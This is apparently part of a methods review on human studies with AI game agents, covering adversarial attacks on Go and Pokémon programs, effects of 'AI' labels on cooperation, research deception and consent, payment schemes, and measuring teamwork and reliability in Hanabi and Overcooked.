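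After losing the first game of the Go match, Shin changed plans and opened the second with a long sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. The South Korean newspaper 서울신문 (Seoul Shinmun), in *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), credited the comeback to a strategy of avoiding fights and securing territory. Three games are too few to show whether the change of plan caused the wins, but a one-game match would have given Shin no chance to try it.

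The Pokémon agent in *VGC-Bench* was strong at first, but experienced players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row. An average over five matches can hide this. Researchers should report results by game number, such as each person's first five and last five games.

The Generals.io agent passed a longer test. Its most frequent opponent, whom the community regards as the best player ever, had 249 games in two months to find a weakness and won only 26% of them. The agent stayed the same throughout, so anything this player learned would have stayed useful. But these were ordinary ladder games, and nobody offered a reward for finding a reliable way to win.

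People can also learn from an agent and become better players in general. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero, describes borrowing ideas from Diplodocus, an agent for the version of the game without negotiation. Diplodocus often played Germany as a naval power, which experienced players usually avoid. If many people learn this way during a long study, the agent's win rate can fall even if nobody has found a specific weakness in its play.

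### Why a high win rate does not rule out a serious weakness

A win rate is an average over the opponents who happened to play. Suppose one player in a thousand knows a trick that beats the agent every time. If the agent plays 380 randomly chosen people once each, there is a 68% chance that it never meets anyone who knows the trick. Even in the long run, the trick would lower its win rate by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. But if someone who knows the trick publishes it, anyone can use it.

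In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. These adversaries won more than 97% of their games when KataGo ran at superhuman settings, although they did not play Go well in general. In their best-known attack, they led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo did not detect that the whole ring was in danger until it was too late to save it.

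Human experts learned the adversaries' method and used it to beat superhuman Go programs consistently, without a computer's help. The method also worked on other strong programs that the adversaries had not trained against.

Elo ratings could not have predicted that an adversary would beat KataGo in 97% of games but lose to ordinary opponents, because the system gives each player a single number. By the Elo formula, a 97% win rate means a lead of about 600 points over KataGo, which would make the adversary by far the best Go player in the world.

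KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from these attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the retrained versions. A newly trained adversary still won 65% of its games against the version from December 2023. The developer added more positions, but another adversary won 56% of its games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. That adversary used a larger, more elongated ring. Another instead tricked KataGo into a move that let the adversary capture two stones.

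The repairs helped, since the win rates fell well below the original 97%. But a repaired program that beat the first adversary could still have been unsafe, so researchers have to train a new adversary against each new version.

A computer can check an agent's moves exactly in a few small games, but Go and Diplomacy are far too large for this. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses such a check for Connect Four and Chomp, and distinguishes superhuman play (beating strong human or computer opponents) from perfect play (choosing a best move in every position). An agent can have a high win rate and still make mistakes that an exact check reveals.

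For larger games, researchers can train an opponent to exploit a fixed copy of the agent. *VGC-Bench* did this with four of its Pokémon agents, some of which had done well in ordinary play. The exploiters won nearly 100% of their games against all four after three million training steps. An exploiter may rely on calculations that no person could do, so researchers should check whether people can learn its method.

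Researchers can also ask people to look for weaknesses in the agent. Participants need recordings of earlier games, unlimited practice against a fixed version of the agent and a prize for a win they can repeat. The report should state how many people tried, for how long and with what help. If they all fail, the agent has withstood that much effort, but a more determined opponent may still beat it.

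## What participants are told, asked to consent to and paid for

People can play differently depending on who they think they are playing with, even if nothing else about the partner differs. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) showed this with 2,234 people in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*. In each round, three players had two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two of them could agree on a split without the third. Every player was human, but the researchers randomly labelled each one "Human" or "AI" on the opponents' screens. Players could not see their own label.

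In groups with both labels, people presented as AI earned 72.5p per round, about 18% less than the 87.9p earned by people presented as human. The "AI" players joined the final agreement slightly less often (83.5% of rounds against 88.2%), but most of the earnings gap came from worse terms when they did join. The terms were worse from the opening offers. When players presented as human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered the "human" 3.3 points on average and the "AI" 2.4. The earnings gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners.

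### Separating the label from the partner's behaviour

When researchers compare a human partner with an AI partner and tell participants the truth, the label and the behaviour change together. A two-by-two design separates them by crossing what the partner is with what participants hear about it. The percentages in this example are invented and show how often people cooperate:

| | Told "human" | Told "AI" |
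|---|---|---|
| Partner is a human | 50% | 40% |
| Partner is an AI | 58% | 48% |

The AI's behaviour must have raised cooperation by 8 points, the difference between partners with the same label (within each column), while the "AI" label must have lowered it by 10, the difference between labels for the same partner (within each row). A study with only truthful labels would compare 50% with 48% and might wrongly conclude that people treat the two partners alike, because the two effects almost cancel out.

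Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) used this design with the prisoner's dilemma in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers had 698 people play at least 50 rounds with a person or a bot and gave about half of them false information about which it was.

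People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans. But telling people that their partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bots' advantage. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this made no difference.

The label had a significant effect only from the second round, so a one-round study could have missed it. When people defected, the bot learned to lower its expectations and became less likely to seek mutual cooperation. The gap in later rounds therefore combines people's reluctance to cooperate with the bot's reaction to it. To measure the reluctance alone, researchers can use a partner with a fixed strategy.

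A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play 50 rounds with each of three partners, described as a human, a rule-based AI and a language model. All three were GPT-4 Turbo. People cooperated 54% of the time with the supposed human and about 48% with each declared AI. Most of this difference came from the 15 men, a pattern that needs testing in a larger sample. The experimenter who entered the moves also posed as the human partner, so the sessions were not blind.

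A study that only compares agents with one another can avoid the problem by giving them all the same truthful label. The label becomes a problem when researchers add a human partner as a benchmark.

### Why some studies find no reluctance

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies in which the agent and the human partner performed equally well. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, measured in standard deviations. A negative value means that people showed less of the response with an agent than with a human.

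| Response | Difference (g) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | 9 |
| Acting morally or feeling guilt | −0.38 | 8 |
| Seeing the partner as competent | −0.46 | 23 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 (not significant) | 13 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 (not significant) | 18 |
| Performance on the task | 0.01 (not significant) | 23 |

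People were less generous to agents than to humans, but played about as strategically and performed about as well with either. In competitive settings they were more satisfied with an agent than with a human (g = 0.49, from six studies). People who only imagined an interaction rated agents much lower on qualities such as rapport and empathy (−0.71), but people who interacted with one did not (0.08). The studies date from 2003 to 2024, so many used much simpler agents than today's.

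Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no effect of labelling a bot as an AI rather than a human in groups. They put 236 people into groups of three people and one bot, which they presented as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. Contributions were 0.4 tokens lower with the "AI" label, and the data were compatible with anything from about 4 tokens lower to 3 higher.

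*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) tested whether chat increases cooperation. The 234 participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2 or another person, and the researchers told them truthfully which it was. People cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds without chat and 84% when they could chat once before each game. Chatting before every round raised this to only 85%, about eight points higher than with a human partner on the same chat schedule.

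Participants cooperated at high rates with both human and AI partners, but their strategies differed. With a human, 40% of participants were best described as playing tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. With the AI, nobody was best described this way, and 40% appeared to cooperate unconditionally. These estimates are rough because the two strategies look identical as long as the partner keeps cooperating, which the AI nearly always did.

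The study can't show whether chat removes people's reluctance to cooperate with machines. No pairs of humans played without chat, so we don't know how much less people cooperate with the AI than with each other when they can't chat. The conditions were also split between two laboratories. The two groups that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, while the group without chat and the human pairs played in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos expect this to matter little because both laboratories recruit similar students.

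The bargaining and shared-pot results probably conflict more because of the tasks than because of the sample sizes. The bargaining gap was 0.44 standard deviations, or about 9 tokens in the shared-pot game. That is well outside the range consistent with the data, even though the range is probably somewhat too narrow because the analysis treated people in the same group as independent.

In the bargaining game, a player can offer the AI less than a person, but in the shared-pot game, holding back tokens hurts the other people as much as the AI. Players in the shared-pot game also saw only the group's total. Groups contributed about as much with a bot that gave everything as with one that gave nothing, so it is not surprising that the bot's label made no difference.

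Mutzner and colleagues also suggest that a human majority may protect against the penalty. The bargaining results are evidence against this as a general rule, because the gap was larger when most players were labelled "Human" (22p) than when most were labelled "AI" (12p).

Another possible explanation is that an AI has no use for money. Cooperating with a person earns that person real money, while an AI's points usually pay nobody. Giving an AI less may be sensible rather than prejudiced, which would fit the finding that people share less with agents but play about as strategically. Godazgar and colleagues tested a similar idea by telling some groups that the AI players were acting on behalf of humans. The gap was 14.8p in those groups and 16.0p in the others. Telling participants this clearly did not eliminate the penalty, though the study could not rule out a modest effect.

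The samples differ too. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues recruited online workers before 2020, Anwar and Georgalos recruited British students in 2026, and most of the people in Jiang and colleagues' study used language models almost every day. None of these studies varied people's experience with AI while keeping the task the same, so the effect of that experience is unknown.

### False labels and scripted partners

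Half of the conditions in the two-by-two design require lying to participants, so that researchers can see how people treat an AI they believe is human. *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which an AI created more closeness than human partners did in deep conversations, but only when participants thought it was a person, and they felt less close to it when they knew it was an AI.

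Researchers can also fake the AI itself. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), someone working secretly for the researchers played recorded messages in a robotic voice, and participants believed the messages came from an autonomous AI judging the same moral problems as they were. This design, called a Wizard-of-Oz study, gives researchers full control over the "AI" responses, including when they are wrong. But it measures how people respond to a script, so it is no evidence about how they would interact with a real agent, which might misunderstand them or change its answer.

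Researchers can go further and misstate how well a real system performs, as *The AI that wasn't* (Collins, 2025) describes. In one experiment, researchers told participants that a model was 85% accurate and chose practice examples to match, although its accuracy on test data was 66.5%. Any trust participants then report is partly trust in the false accuracy figure.

Experimental economists have a strong norm against telling participants things that are untrue, and some of their journals reject papers that break it. Collins argues that people who suspect deception behave differently, and that people who discover it trust the next study less. The loss of trust harms other researchers, especially on online platforms where the same people take many studies. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction use deception much more freely.

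Enough participants doubt what they are told that researchers should measure suspicion. In the bargaining study, 9.2% of participants said they had doubted that the "AI" players were AI systems, and 18.6% in the shared-pot study had doubted the make-up of their group. If 18.6% of people ignore a label that would otherwise change their behaviour by 10 points, the average effect drops to about 8 points. Researchers should ask about suspicion before they reveal the truth, as *Who are you?* (2026) did in a study where an AI secretly impersonated a particular person. Asking people to recall the label is not enough, because they can remember it without believing it.

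Several designs avoid false statements:

- *Use a real agent and say so.* Anwar and Georgalos did this. The cost is that the label and the partner's behaviour stay tied together.
- *Vary how much participants learn.* Researchers can tell everyone that the partner may be a person or an AI, and then tell only half of them which it is. Among those who don't know, any difference between partners comes from behaviour. Among those with an AI partner, the difference between knowing and not knowing is the effect of disclosure. This measures disclosure against uncertainty, which may be a smaller effect than the one against a firm belief that the partner is human.
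- *Vary the wording of a true label.* In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to the same flattering chatbot. Some saw no banner, some saw one stating that it was an AI, and others saw a warning as well, for example that it might agree with them when they were wrong. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.
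- *Withhold the hypothesis.* The consent form in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) stated that participants would talk to an AI that mimics human behaviour. The researchers kept its conversational strategies secret and revealed them in stages during a later interview.

False claims can also distort ratings without changing behaviour. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants who believed that an AI was supporting them expected to do better, but their results did not improve. If the study had measured only expectations, the non-existent AI would have appeared to help.

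### Payment as part of the measurement

Participants learn from the payment rule what counts as doing well. In Jiang and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who always cooperate earn three points each per round, and two who always defect earn one. Payment per point therefore rewards pairs that cooperate. If the researchers had instead offered a prize for finishing ahead of the partner, defecting would have been the safe choice, because a player who always defects can never fall behind. The same agent would then have looked like a much worse partner.

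Participants can also have goals other than the one they are paid for. Jiang and colleagues paid participants in proportion to their own points, yet 63% said they were more eager to outscore the language model than the rule-based AI.

A typical scheme pays everyone a base amount plus a bonus that depends on results. The bonus has to be large enough for participants to notice. In the shared-pot game, each token a player contributed returned 0.375 tokens to that player, so contributing all 100 cost the player 62.5 tokens, or about 4p at 1,500 tokens to the pound. How generous people are with 4p may not predict how generous they would be with more money at stake.

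Paying for a single round or game, drawn at random at the end, raises the stakes without raising the total cost. Godazgar and colleagues paid for one round in ten, with a maximum bonus of £3.06. Anwar and Georgalos paid for one game in seven at 8p per point, and participants earned £14.89 on average, including a £5 fee. Since people don't know which round will count, they have a reason to take each one seriously. The drawback is that luck affects their pay, and someone left out of the chosen agreement in the bargaining study received no bonus.

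In a cooperative game, paying a bonus based on the team's score can change which agent people prefer. Suppose a participant's team delivers ten soups per game with agent A and eight with agent B, but B is more pleasant to play with because it leaves the person more to do. With flat pay, many participants will prefer B. With a bonus of 10p per soup, they earn 20p more per game with A, so anyone who values the more pleasant game at less than 20p has a reason to choose A. The bonus may also make people less patient, since every burnt or forgotten soup costs them money.

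The evidence for this is indirect. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) found that people prefer AI partners that let them contribute meaningfully and take account of what they are trying to do. Teams with one such partner did as well as teams with an agent built to maximize performance, and sometimes better. In that case, a team bonus would give people no reason to abandon the agent they prefer, but it matters when the agent that scores best is not the one people enjoy.

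Researchers can test the effect of a bonus by randomly assigning people to flat pay or a team bonus, with the same average earnings in both groups. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) took a similar approach to decisions made with AI advice, varying the bonus according to how confident the AI was but keeping overall pay equal, so that differences in total pay could not explain differences between groups. Unlike a bonus on the score, letting people stake money on their choice of agent is a way to check a stated preference.

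If there is no test, the pay should at least match the kind of use the study makes claims about. Flat pay suits an agent that people will use for fun, and a team bonus suits one they will use at work, where results matter to them. Researchers should also tell participants what happens to the AI's points. They could give the money those points are worth to a charity or another participant, so that cooperating with the agent benefits someone.

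### Ethical review, consent and what to report

McKee (2023) gives the most detailed guidance for AI researchers in *Human Participants in AI Research*. An independent group with no stake in the results should review the study before data collection starts. Universities have ethics committees for this, and some companies have set up their own. McKee advises avoiding deception where possible. Researchers who deceive participants need a strong justification and should tell them the truth as soon as data collection ends. In the study of false AI support, the researchers also gave participants a second chance to withdraw their consent at that point.

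Consent forms should cover, in plain language, what the study is about, what participants will do, the risks and benefits, the pay, how to withdraw and whom to contact. McKee also wants participants to know what the system they are helping to develop is for, because some may not want to contribute to it. Participants who leave early should still be paid for their time. In multiplayer games, the form should also cover what happens when someone else leaves. When one player dropped out of the shared-pot game, the session ended for the whole group and the others received only the fixed fee.

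Risks can be easy to overlook when the task is a game, but a language model may insult a participant or give bad advice. In *Who are you?*, a facilitator watched every session with the AI and could stop the session if the AI revealed private information about someone else. Deception can also cost participants money. Godazgar and colleagues presented some people as AI without telling them, and the label reduced their expected bonus by an average of 15p. Researchers could make up such a difference after the debriefing.

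McKee recommends an hourly rate based on a living wage rather than the legal minimum, with extra pay if the session overruns. The bonus should come on top of fair base pay, so that people paired with a bad partner are not underpaid.

Many AI papers leave these details out. McKee used a language model to check papers from two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Among those that collected data from people, about 26% reported an ethical review, 18% reported consent and 25% reported payment. Some of the other teams may have followed these practices without reporting them.

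McKee's list of what to report is short enough to fit in an appendix. The shared-pot study covers it:

| What to report | What Mutzner and colleagues reported |
|---|---|
| Ethical review | Approval by University College Dublin's ethics committee, with its reference number |
| Consent | Informed consent from every participant; 37 people who entered did not consent |
| Recruitment | Through Prolific |
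| Sampling | Five sessions over three days, at different times of day |
| Duration | 17 minutes on average |
| Pay | £6 per hour plus £1 per 1,500 tokens, or £8.95 per hour on average |
| Procedure | Instructions, comprehension test, games, survey and debriefing, in order |

Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, have since extended the part on pay. They reviewed 97 papers on decisions that people make with AI help and found that 47 mentioned both base pay and a bonus. Most researchers gave no reason for the amounts they chose. Kaur and colleagues provide a template for recording a payment scheme and the reasons for it, and a public collection where researchers can share theirs. Their review left out games, but co-play studies raise the same central question of which behaviour the payment is supposed to encourage.

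Researchers running co-play studies should report a few details that general guidance does not spell out. They should quote the exact words used to describe the partner to participants and state whether that description was true. They should also report how many participants doubted it and whether the results change when those participants are excluded.

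## Measuring performance and how participants experience an agent

A team score shows what a person and an agent achieved together, but not who did the work or how the person felt about it. In this invented example, four teams each deliver ten soups in a game of Overcooked:

| Team | Soups delivered by the person | Soups delivered by the agent | Person's idle time | Agent's idle time | Useful hand-overs |
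|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 85% | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 5% | 85% | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 10% | 10% | 14 |

The score gives all four agents equal credit, including the one in team 2 that did almost nothing. Biswas and colleagues warn that people may compensate in this way for a partner that is idle or fails to adapt, and that the high score then hides the agent's weakness.

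### What to log

If the software records every action by both players with its time, researchers can calculate all the other measures afterwards.

*Contribution* is each player's share of the work. Researchers should count every step, including onions put in the pot and dishes fetched. Counting deliveries alone would leave out the work of the player in Forced Coordination who only passes things to the cook.

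*Interference* is how often the players get in each other's way. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, a person and an agent moved around a circular arena to catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. The researchers counted "steals", in which the agent caught a target the person was already chasing, and how often the two players' paths crossed. The equivalent in Overcooked is a collision, which happens when one cook tries to step onto the other's square. Narrow kitchens cause more collisions with any partner, so researchers should compare agents only within the same kitchen.

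*Idle time* is a measure from research on robots. *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, 2019) measures how smoothly a person and a robot work together using the person's idle time, the robot's idle time, the time both are active, and the delay between one partner finishing an action and the other starting the next, among other measures. When people watched videos of a simulated team, their impressions of its fluency varied with the person's idle time and the delay, but not with the robot's idle time or the time both were active. Researchers should therefore record each partner's idle time separately. They also need to define "idle", since a player in a cooking game who waits by a pot for the last two seconds of cooking may be playing well.

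None of these measures distinguishes team 3 in the table, whose members worked side by side, from team 4, whose members helped each other. Biswas and colleagues count pairs of actions in which one player's action makes the other's possible, such as putting an onion on the counter for the partner to pick up. The object must end up contributing to the goal, here a served soup, so that useless exchanges don't inflate the count. They also exclude objects that return to the giver unchanged, such as an onion passed back and forth.

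More hand-overs do not always mean a better team. They are unavoidable in Forced Coordination, while in an open kitchen two competent cooks may do best by staying out of each other's way. Counting hand-overs is most useful for comparing agents in a kitchen where cooperation is optional but saves time, such as Counter Circuit.

### Writing the questions

Researchers usually measure how people experience an agent with Likert items, which are statements that participants rate on an ordered scale. Each construct, or quality being measured, such as trust, needs several items because any single answer also reflects how the participant read the sentence or a slip of the mouse. These errors partly cancel out when researchers add the ratings together.

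In their 2021 Hanabi study, Siu and colleagues showed participants 12 statements in random order after every game. Some were negative, such as "I do not trust the agent." Researchers reverse the scores of negative items before adding up all the scores, so that a higher total always means a better opinion. Someone who strongly agrees with everything then gets a middling total instead of a perfect one. However, hurried participants may miss the "not" in a negative statement.

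An item can also measure something other than what the researcher intended. In the same study, participants were split on which agent caused more mental workload. Their comments suggested this was partly because some had found Other-Play so frustrating that they gave up trying to work with it, which lowered their workload. A low rating could mean that the partner was easy to play with or that the person had stopped trying. A separate item about effort would help distinguish the two.

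Participants should rate each agent before they meet the next one, while they still remember it clearly. Rating after every game also shows whether opinions change, but it interrupts play and lengthens the session. The 2021 sessions lasted 1.5 to 2.5 hours. In their 2025 study, Siu and colleagues asked for ratings only after four games with an agent.

### Reliability, and what a low value means

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives consistent results. For a scale with several items, the most common estimate is Cronbach's alpha:

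α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. Suppose a scale has six items, each with a variance of 2, so the item variances add up to 12. If the items are uncorrelated, the total also has a variance of 12 and alpha is 0. If the average correlation between items is 0.5, the variance of the total rises to 42 and alpha is 0.86. With three such items, alpha would be 0.75. A related estimate, McDonald's omega, allows some items to reflect the construct more strongly than others.

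Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.7 as acceptable, 0.8 as good and 0.9 as excellent. A lower value can mean that the items measure different things, that people find them confusing, or that everyone in the sample feels much the same. Low reliability also weakens the observed correlations between the scale and other measures. If the true correlation between liking and score is 0.6, a liking scale with a reliability of 0.5 will show a correlation of only about 0.42, even if the score is free of error.

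A high alpha shows that people answer the items consistently, but not that the items measure the right thing. For example, a trust questionnaire made up of six versions of "I like this agent" would have an excellent alpha but would measure liking instead of trust.

When several people rate the same things, researchers use the intraclass correlation. In its simplest form, it is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated:

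ICC = variance between the things rated / (variance between them + variance among ratings of the same thing)

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, three raters sorted words from participants' written comments under the survey's eight questions and reached an intraclass correlation of 0.868, which indicates strong agreement. A low value would have meant that the raters understood the categories differently or that the comments hardly differed. The statistic has several versions, so researchers should state which one they used.

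A low intraclass correlation is less worrying when the raters are participants judging agents. Suppose the variance between agents is 1 and the variance among people rating the same agent is 9, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.1. One person's rating is then a poor measure of an agent, but the average of 40 people's ratings has a reliability of 0.82. Some of the disagreement may also reflect real differences in preference, because experts and beginners can want different things from a partner.

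### Tested scales and home-made questions

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* introduced two scales for rating an AI partner and tested them in three studies with 409 people. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how cooperative participants found the agent during one task. Its items come from a list of eight qualities of a good partner, including making its intentions clear, being predictable and responding to guidance. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine items in three groups: the team as a whole, the participant's contribution and the partner's contribution. Both scales run from 1 to 6 and have a version for human partners.

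In the first study, 94 students played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. In the second, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot. In the third, 133 electric car drivers rated a trip planner on only the cooperativity scale, because the planner does not act as a teammate.

The researchers started with 15 cooperativity items and dropped one, about whether the partner realised that the two players had different approaches. It fitted poorly with the other items, and students were less sure how to answer it. The remaining 14 had an alpha of at least 0.90 in every condition of all three studies. The Hanabi results show how the parts of the two scales compare:

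| Scale | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Teaming: the team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Teaming: the partner | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 0.69–0.80 |
| Teaming: oneself | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.37–0.50 |

The items about oneself had a low alpha and did not distinguish between partners. People rated their own contribution highly whoever they played with, perhaps because everyone likes to see themselves as cooperative and Hanabi gives players little choice about cooperating. One item also asked whether they had put the shared goal above their own, which makes little sense when both players have the same goal. Alpha was higher with the chatbots (0.57 to 0.78), where people could choose how much effort to put in. The researchers advise reporting the three parts separately and running a pilot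 in which people also rate their confidence in each answer.

The large gap between the two agents is good evidence that the scales can detect a bad partner, but it was an easy test. The learned agent had trained only with the rule-based one, so it was likely to play badly with people. The small gap between the human and the rule-based agent is harder to interpret. Participants learned whether their partner was a person or an AI after playing but before answering the questions, so knowing that it was an AI may have lowered the agent's ratings.

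The researchers also compared the scales with established measures, including ratings of warmth and competence, and found the positive correlations they expected. But participants filled in all the questionnaires in the same session, which can inflate correlations. The researchers have not yet tested whether either scale predicts how well a team performs.

In many agent studies, the researchers write or adapt their own questions. Siu and colleagues took most of their questions from Hoffman's fluency scale. According to an expert checklist in the HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), Hoffman reported the scale's reliability and a test of its validity but did not test whether the items group together as intended. Tests of the original scale don't cover a version with different items, so researchers who adapt a scale should calculate its reliability again.

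*Human-AI Collaboration* used eight single items, one each for qualities such as competence, fun and ease of play. Single items keep a survey short and can point to a specific problem. But researchers cannot calculate alpha for one item, so if two agents get the same competence rating, it is hard to tell whether people saw no difference or the question was too crude to detect one. Writing several items does not guarantee a good scale either. In the chatbot study, the developers of the two new scales wrote four items to measure usefulness, and alpha was only 0.67 to 0.72.

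A sensible compromise is to use a tested scale for the main claim and add a few single items about details of the task.

### How closely liking follows the score in Hanabi

The 2021 Hanabi study tested only two agents, so it could not show how closely participants' liking for an agent follows its score in general. The 2025 study addressed that question with 241 participants and eight agents. One agent played at random, two followed hand-written rules, and five had learned by trial and error. SmartBot, one of the rule-based agents, and Other-Play, one of the learned agents, came from the earlier study. Three of the other learned agents were versions of Off-Belief Learning, a method designed to stop agents from developing private signals.

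Participants watched a video explaining the rules and had to pass a test on them. Each then played four games with one randomly chosen agent and four with another, knowing them only as the "first bot" and "second bot". The first game with each agent was practice. Participants earned $5 plus $1 for each point in their average score, so they had a reason to care about points.

After each set of games, participants rated eight statements from 1 to 7. The researchers added up the scores for six of them to get a teamwork rating. These six covered teamwork, trust, predictability, mutual understanding and expected future performance. The researchers give the rating's range as 0 to 35, although six seven-point items scored from zero would have a maximum of 36. They do not report Cronbach's alpha for the rating.

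They then calculated how strongly the teamwork rating correlated with the score and with measures from games between AI agents. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score, same training method | not calculated | 0.23 |
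| Cross-play score, different methods | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Action entropy | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

People tended to prefer agents they scored well with, but the relationship was weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight line accounts for, so the score accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings with the random agent included and 4% without it. The random agent raises the figure because it scores almost nothing and everyone dislikes it. The lower figure is more relevant for choosing between competent agents.

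Action entropy measures how varied an agent's moves are. It is −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the agent's moves that are of a given kind and the sum is over the 20 kinds of move in two-player Hanabi. An agent that used all 20 equally often would score 3.0. The random agent scored 2.91, and the others ranged from 2.56 to 2.82. Excluding the random agent, people preferred agents with more varied play. Including it cancelled out this relationship, because it had the most varied play and the lowest ratings. Variety may just be a sign of good strategy, so making an agent's moves more varied would not necessarily make people like it more.

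Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's scores with other AI agents can predict people's ratings of it better than its scores with people can. The evidence for this is weak. Self-play scores correlated more strongly with ratings than scores with people did only when they included the random agent. Cross-play scores between agents trained by the same method with different seeds had a slightly higher correlation (0.23 against 0.20), but that figure leaves out the rule-based agents, which have no training seeds to vary. Each agent also has a single self-play score averaged over many games, while its score with a person comes from just three games and depends heavily on the luck of the deck. Finally, the study compared only eight agents, which is a small sample for judging differences among agents, however many people take part.

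### The effect of visibly bad moves

The 2025 study also gave participants a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". The researchers did not define a questionable move, so that participants would use their own judgement. They then compared the clicks with two obvious mistakes, in which the agent discarded a card that its information showed was playable or played a card that its information showed would fail.

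In games between AI agents, each mistake made up about 1% of moves or less, apart from the random agent's discards. But the discarding mistake accounted for 13% of the clicks that followed a discard, and the playing mistake for 43% of the clicks that followed a played card. People clearly notice these moves. Still, most clicks followed moves that were not obvious mistakes, so removing the mistakes would not remove every reason to complain.

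Without the random agent, each additional percentage point of discarding mistakes was associated with a teamwork rating about nine points lower. None of the seven remaining agents made this mistake on more than about 0.5% of its turns, so the nine-point figure extrapolates beyond the data. Across the observed range, the predicted drop is about 4.5 points.

Mistake counts taken from a log can be misleading. Across all eight agents, those that made the playing mistake more often tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.33). The random agent and HolmesBot, a weak rule-based agent, tended to lose so quickly that they rarely had enough information about their cards to make this mistake. When the researchers left both out, the correlation became negative, as one would expect. A better measure would divide the number of mistakes by the number of turns on which the agent could have made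 one.

### Comparing the two Hanabi studies

In both studies, an agent's score was a poor guide to how much participants liked it, but the studies differed on which agents participants liked. In 2021, participants preferred SmartBot to Other-Play, which raised the question of whether people dislike learned agents in general. The 2025 results suggest that they do not, because the Off-Belief Learning agents received some of the highest ratings, above SmartBot's. SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings in 2025.

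The mix of participants may explain why the gap between SmartBot and Other-Play shrank. The dislike of Other-Play in 2021 came mainly from experienced players, who made up most of that sample. In 2025, only 93 of the 241 participants rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or higher. Analyzing the 2025 ratings by experience could test this explanation.

The 2021 study also shows that the wording of a question affects how closely the answers follow the score. Ratings of how well the team played and how well the game went rose slightly with the score (correlations of about 0.28), but ratings of how well the agent played did not. A researcher who asks only about "the game" may therefore mistake satisfaction with the result for approval of the agent.

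### When score and experience disagree

*Human-AI Collaboration* provides a second case, in a faster game. Each of its 287 participants played with two of five agents, once with up to five targets on the screen and once with up to 15. All five agents used the same planning method:

- *Ignorant* went after the best targets it could find, whatever the person was doing.
- *Omit* left alone any target the person was chasing or would catch on the way.
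- *Divide* also kept to the half of the arena away from the person.
- *Delay* worked like Omit but paused between targets for about as long as the person did.
- *Bottom-Feeder* also worked like Omit but chased the least valuable targets.

With few targets, teams scored highest with the Ignorant agent, closely followed by the Omit agent. With many targets, they scored slightly higher with Omit, but the difference was not significant. Yet when participants chose which of their two agents they preferred, they picked Ignorant only 20% of the time with few targets and 23% with many, compared with 65% and 62% for Omit.

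The logs help explain why. The gap between the person's points and the agent's predicted the choice, though neither score clearly did so alone. People preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own, and minded falling behind more than being ahead. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that stole from them. A team score combines the two players' points, so it doesn't show this gap.

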